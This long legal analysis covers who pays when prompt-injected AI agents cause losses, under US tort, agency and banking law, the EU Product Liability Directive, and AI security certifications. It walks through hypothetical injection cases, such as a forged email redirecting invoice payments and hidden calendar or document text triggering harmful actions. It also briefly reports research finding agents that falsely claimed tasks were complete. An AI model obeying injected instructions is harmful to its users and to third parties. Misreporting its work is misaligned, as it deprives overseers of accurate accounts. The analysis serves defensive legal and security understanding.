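| 100 emails from attackers who send 15 each | About $6,500 | About $65,300 | Only with the weaker model |

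With the stronger model, the manufacturer would have a duty to provide the step once it could expect about 41 such persistent attackers a year. The experts for each side will therefore disagree about whether to expect persistent attackers or only occasional malicious emails. The plaintiff has the burden of proof, which favours a deployer whose model has a low attack success rate and who has few recorded attacks.

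The test concerns losses to other people, but in the invoice case the manufacturer was mainly careless with its own money, if it was careless at all. The vendor would use the same arithmetic to argue that the manufacturer was partly at fault.

The vendor's position is worse, because one design choice affects every customer. Suppose it has 200 customers like the manufacturer, all using the 0.2% model, and could spend $100,000 on a confirmation feature that each customer can run for $3,000 a year. If the feature prevents $9,800 in losses per customer a year, the total benefit after the customers' running costs is $1.36 million a year. Even if a single deployer need not build a safeguard for itself, perhaps the vendor should have built it for everyone.

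Juries seldom do this calculation. They usually hear an instruction about reasonable care and evidence of what similar companies do, but following common practice is not a complete defence. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although most of the industry did not have them. FKKS expects the standard for AI agents to rise quickly, so that deploying one with little oversight could soon look negligent even if it seems reasonable today.

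### Product liability

Strict product liability lets a person injured by a defective product recover without proving that its maker was careless. This rule would matter if a prompt injection caused an agent to change a medicine dose or disable a machine's safety controls. It probably would not help the manufacturer recover a stolen payment, because the economic loss rule applies here too.

A claimant would first have to show that the agent is a product. Courts have traditionally kept words and ideas out of product liability, and they disagree about apps. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida held that the Character.AI app was a product where her claims concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it. Morrison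 Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* treats this as a significant change for software.

The ruling has limited value as a precedent because the court was deciding only whether the case could proceed, and no jury heard it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). A larger test may come from the suits against OpenAI that California courts combined in February in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Those suits also concern harm to users' mental health and safety, and none of their legal theories depends on an outside attacker.

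The distinction in Garcia would suit an injection victim fairly well, because the complaint would be about a design that let an incoming email change a bank account rather than about an idea the agent expressed.

**Design defect.** In many states, the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design. A commentary in National Law Review notes that developers may resist this test because nobody can trace a model's output to a specific piece of programming. That objection helps the model provider more than the vendor. A claimant does not need to know why the model followed the email in order to show that the accounting software could have blocked the change. FKKS lists the lack of human approval for high-stakes actions among the defects a plaintiff could allege.

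To win a failure-to-warn claim, a claimant must show that a proper warning would have prevented the harm. Under the Florida law that the Garcia court described, a claimant who already knew of the danger or ignored the label cannot show this. The manufacturer would struggle to make this claim if its security team had read the system card. But a warning does not excuse every bad design. If the vendor could have cheaply prevented the theft, it should not escape liability for a dangerous default by describing the danger deep in a manual.

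The model provider may face a claim as the maker of a component. The Garcia court let such a claim against Google proceed because the complaint alleged that Google had supplied technology for the chatbot and substantially participated in integrating it. A provider that helps to design an invoice agent could face a similar claim. A provider that sells the same programming interface to thousands of firms has a better defence, unless the model itself is defective. A claimant would struggle to prove that a model is defective because of a weakness that all its competitors share, though a much higher attack success rate than theirs would help.

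### Who is bound by what the agent does

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, the principal, with the principal's consent. FKKS expects courts to treat an AI agent as software and to ask what its deployer authorised. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court took a similar approach in Amazon v. Perplexity, decided on August 4, 2026. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, the court considered whether Perplexity's shopping assistant broke the federal anti-hacking statute by using Amazon's website for customers. It held that the assistant was a tool and that the customer was the one who accessed the site.

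The decision gives little guidance on who pays when a tool goes wrong. It depended on the wording of one statute and on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges said they were not creating a general legal regime for AI agents and observed that almost no case law exists on how to allocate responsibility for them.

An injected agent could also commit its deployer to a contract. Suppose a malicious email makes the manufacturer's agent order 10,000 parts from an honest supplier. The order would probably bind the manufacturer. UETA allows an "electronic agent" to form a contract even if no person reviewed the order. The supplier could also rely on apparent authority, which exists when a principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone may act for it. If the supplier had written the malicious email, it could not claim to have believed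 the agent was authorized, and the manufacturer could cancel the contract for fraud.

Authority to do a job does not always include authority to spend money on it. Yao recounts how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The organisers threatened to bar Heyneman from the event, and he eventually paid almost €4,000 to attend. No attacker was involved, but an injection would raise a similar legal question about whether the user's instructions, and what the other side could see of them, covered a commitment of that size.

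Under UETA's rules on errors, if two companies have agreed on a security procedure, and one skips it and so misses an error in a message between them, the other may be able to undo the effect of that error. This rule fits the theft badly because the invoice thief was not a party to any such agreement. A separate provision lets individuals reverse a transaction if they made an error while dealing with *someone else's* electronic agent and the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. That is narrower than Stern and Greenwood's reading, which treats the provision as broad protection for people whose shopping agents make mistakes. The manufacturer could not use it, and a consumer whose own agent was hijacked would have a hard time doing so.

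Companies have had little success arguing that an AI system is a separate wrongdoer. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The decision does not bind American courts and did not involve an attack on the chatbot, but an American judge would very likely find the argument just as weak.

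In Mobley v. Workday, the legal agent is a company. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied for jobs with its customers. In 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed because employers had plausibly delegated their traditional task of rejecting candidates to Workday, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. In 2026 the court added that Workday could be liable under California's employment law independently of its customers, as Duane Morris reports in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

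If hidden text in some CVs systematically pushed down applicants in a protected group, those applicants might be able to sue the vendor of the CV-screening agent directly. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that this theory works because the federal employment statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. The theory does not transfer easily to invoices, because no similar definition makes an accounting vendor responsible for its customers' payments.

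### Recovering the payment from a bank

The manufacturer will probably contact its bank first. Most business transfers are governed by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have enacted with few changes. Under Article 4A, a customer bears the loss from a payment it authorised. The clerk released the batch, so the bank followed a valid order and owes nothing.

Who bears the loss is less obvious if the agent sends payments itself. A bank can treat even an unauthorised order as the customer's own if the two agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. A judge decides whether the procedure was commercially reasonable based on the customer's wishes, its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers do. An agent misled by an injected email would use the correct credentials, so the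 procedure would work as designed. The customer can still shift the loss to the bank by proving that the thief did not get in through the customer's own people or systems, but the email came in through those systems.

A company that refuses an approval step may have to bear the loss from a fraudulent transfer. In Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth (2014), thieves transferred $440,000 from the account of a company that had declined its bank's offer of a system requiring two people to approve each transfer. A federal appeals court ruled that the company had to bear the loss. A manufacturer that turns off its bank's second approval so that its agent can work faster should expect the same result, and the bank would not need to cite the model's success rate.

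Victims also have difficulty recovering money from the thief's bank. In Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union (2025), someone posing as a supplier emailed new bank details to a company, which then paid him about $559,000. The name on the payments did not match the name on the account. A federal appeals court held that the receiving credit union could rely on the account number because it did not actually know of the mismatch.

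Consumers have better protection. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a consumer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft generally loses no more than $50 to unauthorised transfers. After that, the limit rises to $500, and the consumer can lose more by failing to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank statement that shows it. A separate federal law limits losses from unauthorised credit card use to $50.

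These limits may not apply to transfers made by a hijacked agent. A transfer usually counts as authorised if the consumer gave the means of access to whoever started it, but as unauthorised if a thief obtained a password by fraud. When a thief tricks an agent that already has the password, the consumer gave access to the agent but not to the thief. If a court borrowed the reasoning of Amazon v. Perplexity and treated the agent as the consumer's tool, the bank could argue that the consumer made the transfer. The better view is that the thief made it, using the tool, because the law is meant to protect people from payments they never agreed to. No court seems to have settled the question.

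### What a published rate proves

A published attack success rate can be evidence for and against almost everyone in the case. It can be used against the developer that published it, as the developer's own statement that some attacks succeed, and against the vendor or the manufacturer, to show that a warning was available. Either way, an expert would have to explain what the benchmark implies for the particular agent in the case.

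| Party | How the rate can hurt it | How the rate can help it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Proves that it knew the model could fail | Shows that it tested the model and disclosed the risk |
| Agent vendor | Shows that it gave the agent risky permissions despite a warning | Shows that it chose a comparatively robust model |
| Manufacturer | Weakens a failure-to-warn claim and increases its share of the fault | Supports a decision to omit an expensive precaution |
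| Supplier | Hardly at all, since it never chose the agent | Helps to prove that the theft was foreseeable |

A developer would probably not do better to publish nothing, because negligence covers what a company should have known as well as what it knew, and a claimant can demand internal test results during a lawsuit. In Garcia, allegations about Google's internal research helped persuade the court that Google might have known of the danger. A developer that tests and stays silent would know of the danger without having warned anyone. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* calls records of safety tests "a crucial defense" in a lawsuit.

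That defence works only if the developer reports the rate accurately and the warning reaches someone who can act on it. A model provider's system card may warn the vendor, but the vendor cannot assume that every small business will find it. Nobody warned the supplier, so the published rate is no defence to the supplier's claim on that ground. If a developer publishes a rate of 90.93% and then leaves the agent's defaults unchanged, the claimant can also use the published rate as strong evidence against the developer.

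Logs of the incident will often matter more than general rates. Yao proposes using the record of the interaction as the main evidence of where an agent departed from what its user authorised. The record should come from software outside the model, because Shapira and colleagues found agents reporting tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. In the invoice case, such a log would show which email the agent read, which field it changed, and what the clerk saw before releasing the money.

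### Regulators and the White House

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act without a private lawsuit. It can treat misleading security claims as deceptive, and poor security as unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. In FTC v. Wyndham (2015), a federal appeals court let the agency pursue a hotel group after hackers broke into its computers three times. The judges thought the company could hardly claim surprise after the second break-in. If a publicised attack keeps working against an AI agent, the agent's makers would be in a similar position.

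The FTC's power is also limited. In LabMD v. FTC (2018), another appeals court threw out an order because it required a company to make its security reasonable without specifying how. An order about an agent would need concrete terms, such as a payment limit or a test before each release. Even if the FTC won, it might recover nothing for the manufacturer, because in 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the agency's power to recover money.

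California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It leaves other defences intact, including those based on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The effect on prompt injection cases is modest, because a vendor would seldom need the barred argument when it can argue that a criminal was responsible.

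The Trump administration has chosen existing liability law over new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Bessent also refused to give AI companies a "liability shield", according to Pringle (2026) in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. On October 9 a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. The group did not specify the consequences of failing to do so, as Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

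These statements do not give the manufacturer a new claim, because most liability law comes from state courts and legislatures. Legal experts Eastland interviewed doubt that existing law is strong enough. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime for a human and leave nobody liable. One reason is that the main federal hacking law requires intent. In an injection case, a human attacker does have intent, so that requirement matters less here than the difficulty of finding the attacker.

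The economic loss rule is a larger obstacle to the administration's policy. Lawsuits can push developers to prevent injections only if the people who lose money can recover it from the developers. In many states, the rule prevents a business whose agent pays a thief from recovering the money from the developer unless a contract allows it. Members of Congress have proposed new liability rules for developers, but for now the manufacturer's best chance of recovering its $50,000 is the agreement it signed with its vendor.

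## Who pays by default under European product liability law

From 9 December 2026, a person harmed by a hijacked agent will be able to claim compensation in much of the EU without proving that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes the maker of a defective product pay for certain kinds of harm, and it expressly includes software. Those kinds of harm do not include the theft of business funds, so the manufacturer whose agent caused a €40,000 payment to a thief must again rely on its contract and on national law.

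### Where the new rules apply

A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must adopt by 9 December. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria published a draft in October, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

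| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared by August | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps by August | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress by August | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

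Some states in the lower rows may have finished since. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot sue a company on the directive itself, because a directive binds states, not private parties. Courts there must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Northern Ireland must implement the directive by the same date, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

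The new rules cover products placed on the market or first put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. An agent bought in November 2026 could still come under the new rules if a later software update counts as a substantial modification, because such a modification creates a new product. If the vendor replaces the underlying model with one that is much easier to hijack, the customer could argue that the update increased the risk. The vendor could reply that its original risk assessment had foreseen changes of model, which may defeat the argument.

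### Which companies are liable

The Product Liability Directive treats software as a product whether the customer installs it or reaches it through the cloud, so it covers agents that run only on a web page. The Cyber Resilience Act probably does not cover those agents. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a vendor that builds such software into a commercial agent is liable for its defects.

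The directive calls the liable maker the "manufacturer". In the invoice case this is the agent vendor, and the manufacturing company that bought the agent is a customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a firm that puts its own brand on somebody else's agent also counts as the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. Where several firms are liable for the same damage, the person can claim the whole amount from any of them.

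A model provider can be liable as the maker of a defective component unless it proves that the defect lies in the design of the finished product. That defence should often succeed after a prompt injection, because the vendor decides what the agent can do. As in American law, a provider is more likely to be liable if it helped to design the agent or if its model is unusually easy to hijack.

### Who may claim, and for what

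Under Article 5, only natural persons can claim for their own damage. An insurer that has paid such a person can take over the claim. Article 6 limits the damage to three kinds:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for professional purposes.

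There is no longer a €500 threshold for property damage, and member states may not cap total liability. The rules for mixed use are less generous for data than for property. If a freelancer uses one laptop for work and private life, she can claim compensation for damage to the laptop, but not for the loss of a folder that she also uses for work.

The recitals of the European Union's directive explain the purpose of its articles, and Recital 24 says that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. The directive therefore probably also excludes the loss of a consumer whose shopping agent sends €2,000 of her savings to a thief. Her lawyer could argue that money in a bank account is property, but Recital 24 makes that argument hard to accept.

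### Three losses compared

If an invoice is paid to a fraudster, the manufacturer that lost the money cannot claim because it is a company. An individual could not claim either, because the loss is purely financial. Neither the model's attack success rate nor the quality of the vendor's design changes this. The contract may not help much. ActuIA reports that when JPMorgan's own AI agent causes losses, the client bears them.

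Article 2 preserves claims under national contract and fault rules, which differ between countries. German tort law generally protects listed interests such as health and property, but does not cover a company's purely financial losses. French law can in principle compensate any kind of loss caused by fault. The manufacturer would therefore have a better chance in France of suing a model provider with which it had no contract, but it would still have to prove that the provider was at fault and that the fault caused the payment.

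Suppose a consumer asks an agent to tidy her cloud storage, and hidden text in a shared document makes the agent permanently delete 15 years of family photos. She is a natural person and the data are private, so the directive covers the loss. Her compensation may still be small. If she has a backup, or the vendor restores the files free of charge, she has no material loss. If a specialist charges €600 to recover them, she can claim the €600. If nobody can recover the photos, their sentimental value is a non-material loss, and whether she gets anything for it depends on national law.

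She would have no product liability claim for any photos she had sold as a part-time photographer, because those files would count as professional data. If the attacker had copied the photos without deleting them, she would need to use data protection law instead. The vendor could have avoided most of this dispute by keeping deleted files for 30 days.

Suppose a voice assistant follows instructions hidden in a calendar invitation and tells a connected boiler to heat the water to 75°C, and the water scalds a child. The EU Product Liability Directive clearly covers the injury, including medical costs, but compensation for pain depends on national law.

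The family would have a claim against the assistant's vendor if the assistant was defective. The boiler maker is also liable for defects in the assistant if it presented the assistant as part of its boiler. The boiler maker has not consented to the connection merely by making it technically possible. But a court must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products on the boiler, so a boiler that accepts any temperature from any connected software could itself be defective.

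### Proving the defect

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The expectations that count are those of the public at large, so security engineers' low expectations of language models do not lower the standard. Courts must consider the product's presentation, its foreseeable use and any safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. According to Recital 32, a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective.

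A family that sues over the boiler will not know how often the assistant failed its vendor's tests. Under Article 9, once claimants have presented enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. A well-advised claimant would ask for the results in each test scenario, the safeguards that were on by default, earlier reports of similar attacks, and the log of the incident. Trade secrets do not automatically justify refusing disclosure, but the court can protect them. The defendant can also ask for evidence, for example on whether the family had installed the latest update.

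The right to disclosure applies against the defendant. The directive does not harmonise disclosure by third parties, so a claimant who sues only the vendor may be unable to get the model provider's unpublished tests. What a claimant can get also depends on national procedure. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order a defendant to compile new documents from existing information. Finland's draft does not require new material and rules out enforcement by fines.

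Article 10 then eases the burden of proof through presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut.

A court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, or if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The second ground will probably matter more from December 2027, when the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act begin. A court also presumes a defect after an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary circumstances, such as the recitals' example of an exploding glass bottle. The family could argue that it is just as obvious a malfunction when a calendar invitation causes a boiler to scald a child. The vendor would answer that the assistant worked normally until a criminal attacked it. The family has the better argument, because reading a calendar is ordinary use and nobody needs an expert to see that the result was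 wrong.

If the court finds a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes the causal link. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. Under Recital 48, a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to show this difficulty. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording, which may make this presumption easier to obtain there.

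A published success rate of 2% makes it plausible that injections can succeed, which may be enough to obtain disclosure. Evidence of the incident is still needed to show that an injection caused this injury, since the family might have set the temperature by mistake.

### Does a known rate lower the safety people can expect?

A vendor could argue that everybody now knows agents sometimes follow a stranger's instructions, so nobody is entitled to expect one that never does. Consumers likewise accept that a kitchen knife can cut them and do not call it defective.

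The comparison with a knife is weak because a knife has to cut to be useful, while an agent doesn't have to obey strangers. Under Recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Publishing a prompt injection success rate in a system card, which few consumers will read, should therefore not lower the standard of safety the agent has to meet.

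The claimant's opposing argument is that the vendor knew of the weakness and sold the product anyway. This would be powerful evidence of negligence, but liability under the directive depends on whether the product was safe enough, not on what its maker knew. The public is not entitled to expect perfect safety, and under Article 7 a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. A competitor's lower rate therefore does not prove a defect by itself, although it can help show what level of safety was achievable.

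The harm a successful injection can do should matter more than the success rate alone. Suppose 100,000 homes use the assistant and each receives one malicious invitation a year. At a success rate of 0.2%, attackers would take control in about 200 homes. The assistant is probably not defective if they can only switch on a lamp, but if they can scald someone, 200 cases a year already seem too many. A rate of 3.1%, or 3,100 homes, would make the scalding claim easier to prove. A fixed temperature limit would make the device reasonably safe at either rate.

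Every copy of an agent also shares the same weakness. Under Recital 30, a court can find a product defective without proof of its actual defect if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The recital's context is high-risk products such as life-sustaining medical devices, so courts may not extend it to an email assistant. If they did, a ruling that one copy of an agent is defective could make many other claims over that agent easier to win.

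### Does the defence for undiscoverable defects survive publication?

Under Article 11, a maker is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a vendor cannot rely on not having read the research. Developers have published the success rates of prompt injection attacks for years, so the defence should fail if the defect is the agent's general susceptibility to injection.

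The vendor might define the defect more narrowly, as its failure to resist one newly invented text. The defence would then succeed after almost every new attack, even though the published tests show that such texts can be invented. A court should accept the narrower definition only for a truly new kind of attack, such as one through a channel that no researcher had considered. Even then, the vendor must show that the defect stayed undiscoverable for as long as the vendor controlled the product, including any period in which it could supply updates. Finland's draft does not allow the defence, while Germany and several other states keep it.

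A vendor also cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if the cause was software under its control or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The directive makes a vendor that can provide such updates liable for the harm if it does not, though the directive does not itself oblige anyone to provide them.

### Attackers, careless users and terms of service

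Under Article 13, an attacker's involvement does not reduce the maker's liability. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. If the scalded child's losses come to €50,000 and the assistant was defective, its vendor owes the full amount, whereas courts in some American states would deduct the attacker's share. But the claimant still has to establish a defect, and a successful attack alone does not do so.

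The injured person's own fault can reduce the award, for example if they negligently failed to install an update that would have stopped the attack. Vendors will probably also blame users who approved a dangerous action without reading the request, but this argument is limited because foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration. If an assistant asks for approval 40 times a day, the vendor should expect people to stop reading the requests.

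Under Article 15, a maker cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. A term in which the user "accepts all risks of prompt injection" would therefore not defeat the family's claim.

### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive left uncovered

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The directive would have left national law to decide which losses could be compensated, but it would have made fault easier to prove, for companies as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's proven fault caused what the system did.

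The proposal would have helped the manufacturer only a little. Its invoice agent is not high-risk, so the disclosure rule would not have applied, and the presumption would have applied only if a court found causation excessively difficult to prove. German tort law would still have generally barred the manufacturer from recovering purely financial losses. The withdrawal matters more to a job applicant who loses an interview because another candidate's CV contained hidden instructions. Recruitment agents are high-risk, so that applicant could have asked for the evidence under the proposal, but must now rely on national procedure, data protection law or discrimination law.

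Parliament debated the gap in October 2026. Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, while Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act does not reimburse the manufacturer. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which the manufacturer has to pay for. The new Product Liability Directive already treats software in much the same way for injuries caused by defective consumer products.

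Van Sparrentak also wants a liability law to cover testing and development, where the gap is clearer. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate about who is responsible when agents cause harm before their commercial release. Under Article 11, a maker is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. If an unreleased agent follows an injected instruction during a test and deletes a stranger's photos, the stranger will probably have to prove the developer's fault under national law.

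## What a security certificate does and does not prove

An agent vendor that does not publish an attack success rate may still offer the manufacturer a security certificate. What the certificate proves depends on what the assessor examined. Some assessors examine how the vendor runs its organisation, some examine the product's controls, and a few test how the agent behaves under attack. Only an attack test gives direct evidence of whether a forged email could make the agent change a supplier's bank details.

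| Scheme | What it examines | What it can show about injection |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organisation manages information security | Somebody is responsible for security risks in general |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | The organisation has a process for AI risks, which may include injection |
| SOC 2 | A service company's controls, such as access rules | General controls worked as the company described them |
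| ETSI EN 304 223 | The security of an AI model or system throughout its life | The vendor considered injection and tested security, if somebody checked the claim |
| AIUC-1 | One agent's controls and its behaviour in adversarial tests | Outsiders attacked the agent and the vendor dealt with the findings |

### Why most certificates leave injection out

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assign responsibility for its AI, assess the risks, decide how to treat them and review the results. An auditor checks that the company follows this process. The standard sets no minimum level of resistance to attack, so a company could in principle record that 30% of injections succeed against its agent, formally accept the risk, and keep its certificate.

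Anthropic announced an ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025. In September 2026 it reported that 90.93% of attack attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without filters in the deliberately demanding coding test. This result is compatible with the certificate, because Anthropic found a weakness, published it and offers filters that reduce it, and a management standard should encourage roughly that behaviour. But a buyer who took the certificate as proof that Opus 5 could resist that attacker would have been badly wrong.

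UiPath, which sells business automation software, already held ISO 42001 certification when it sought a certificate for its agents. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* explains that customers care less about whether a company has an AI programme than about whether they can trust its agents in adversarial conditions.

A SOC 2 report has a similar gap. An accounting firm tests whether a service company's controls satisfy criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). It might confirm that only authorised staff can log in to the invoice agent's servers and that the vendor reviews changes to its code. The forged email can succeed even if all these controls work, because it arrives through an inbox the agent is supposed to read. The security executive Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2's scope does not include risks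 specific to agents. A vendor could add an injection control voluntarily, so a buyer should still read the list of controls.

The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 covers AI systems themselves and treats indirect prompt injection as one of the threats specific to AI. It requires developers to test security before release and recommends independent testers, but it does not set a maximum attack success rate. Because it is a set of requirements and not a certificate, a vendor's claim to meet it may rest on the vendor's own assessment. Meeting the standard does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, although meeting prEN 18282 may one day do so.

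As of December 2026, government security schemes such as Common Criteria, FedRAMP and the EU's certification schemes do not appear to require a prompt injection test for agents.

Common Criteria is an international scheme in which licensed laboratories evaluate security products, and the EU's first cybersecurity certification scheme, EUCC, builds on it. The laboratory evaluates the security functions the vendor lists in a document called a security target. A vendor could therefore obtain a certificate for an agent's login and encryption while leaving prompt injection out of the security target.

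FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for US federal agencies, requires independent assessors to try to break into each service. But an attacker can inject instructions through an email without breaking in, because the agent opens email as part of its work. In 2025 the US standards agency NIST proposed AI-specific additions, including some for agents, to the catalogue of controls that FedRAMP uses. Until those additions are adopted, an agency that wants an injection test will have to request one itself.

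### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 is a certificate designed for AI agents, and it covers attacks on them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed American startup, launched it in 2025. The July 2026 text of AIUC-1 accompanies *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AIUC's response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The table lists the requirements that matter most for prompt injection.

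| Requirement | Main controls | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| B001: adversarial robustness | Testing at least quarterly, including prompt injection and simulated malicious tool calls | Testers send emails that try to take control of the agent |
| B002 and B005: detection and filtering | Monitoring for injection patterns and automatic filtering of inputs | A filter catches a hidden command, though it may miss a plausible false statement |
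| B006: unauthorised actions | Technical limits on which systems the agent can reach | The agent cannot open the payroll system |
| D003: tool calls | Approved functions, checks on their inputs, rate limits, transaction caps and logs | The software rejects a payment above the cap |
| D004: testing of tool calls | Outside experts test at least every three months whether the agent exceeds its authority | Testers try to make the agent change bank details |

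Human approval of sensitive tool calls would help the manufacturer most, but AIUC classes it as supplemental, which makes it optional. An agent could therefore earn the certificate while changing bank details without asking anyone. Transaction caps are among the main controls, but the standard does not specify their size, and a cap on payments would not prevent a change to a supplier's record.

AIUC and an outside auditor divide the work of certification. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), from the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the applicant's controls, helps to close them, and then tests the agent. The auditor then decides whether the evidence meets the standard. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, notes that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs.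 AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the certificate lasts 12 months, and the vendor must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it.

The published requirements do not set a maximum attack success rate for passing. B001 requires the vendor to record outcomes, assign someone to each finding and set deadlines for fixing it. For D004, *Third-party testing of tool calls*, an online copy of the requirement on myctrl.tools, lists the expected evidence as a report with the risks tested, the method, the findings and the repair schedule. On that wording, a report that 20% of attacks succeeded, with a plan to fix the causes, could satisfy the requirement, just as a report of 0.2% could. AIUC may apply a limit when it reviews the results, but a buyer could not find that limit in the published requirements.

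It is reasonable to oppose a universal limit on the rate of successful attacks, because the tolerable rate depends on what the agent can do, and a fixed limit would reward vendors for finding weak attackers. Each vendor should still choose its own limit before the test and disclose the result. AIUC itself recommends that financial institutions record test conditions, acceptance criteria and results for their riskier systems. A buyer can ask the vendor of an AIUC-1 agent for the same record.

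The standard gives a 10% change in evaluation results as an example of a change that needs approval within the company. That threshold is far too loose for prompt injection if the vendor measures the share of attacks resisted. On OpenAI's connector test, an eighteenfold rise in failures lowered the score by only 3.5%. A change of model needs approval regardless of its effect on the score, but the vendor's own staff give that approval.

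### ElevenLabs and UiPath

ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, says its certificate is based on 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories, and presents these tests as proof that its agents are robust enough for business use. It does not say how many tests the agents failed or how many involved prompt injection.

The average is about 417 tests per category. The published total is consistent with no successful attacks in 417 independent injection tests, which would put the 95% upper bound on the success rate for similar attacks at about 0.7%. It is also consistent with 40 successful attacks, a measured rate of almost 10%.

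UiPath (2026) announced its AIUC-1 certificate on March 9, after an audit by Schellman. TechIntelPro (2026) reports that the certificate covers UiPath's document-extraction product, Agents and Autopilot, and that the process involved over 2,000 technical evaluations. Document extraction is close to what an invoice agent does, so this certificate is more relevant to the manufacturer than one for voice agents. But the scenarios also cover data protection and error prevention (Tarre, 2026), so only some of the 2,000 evaluations would have been attacks.

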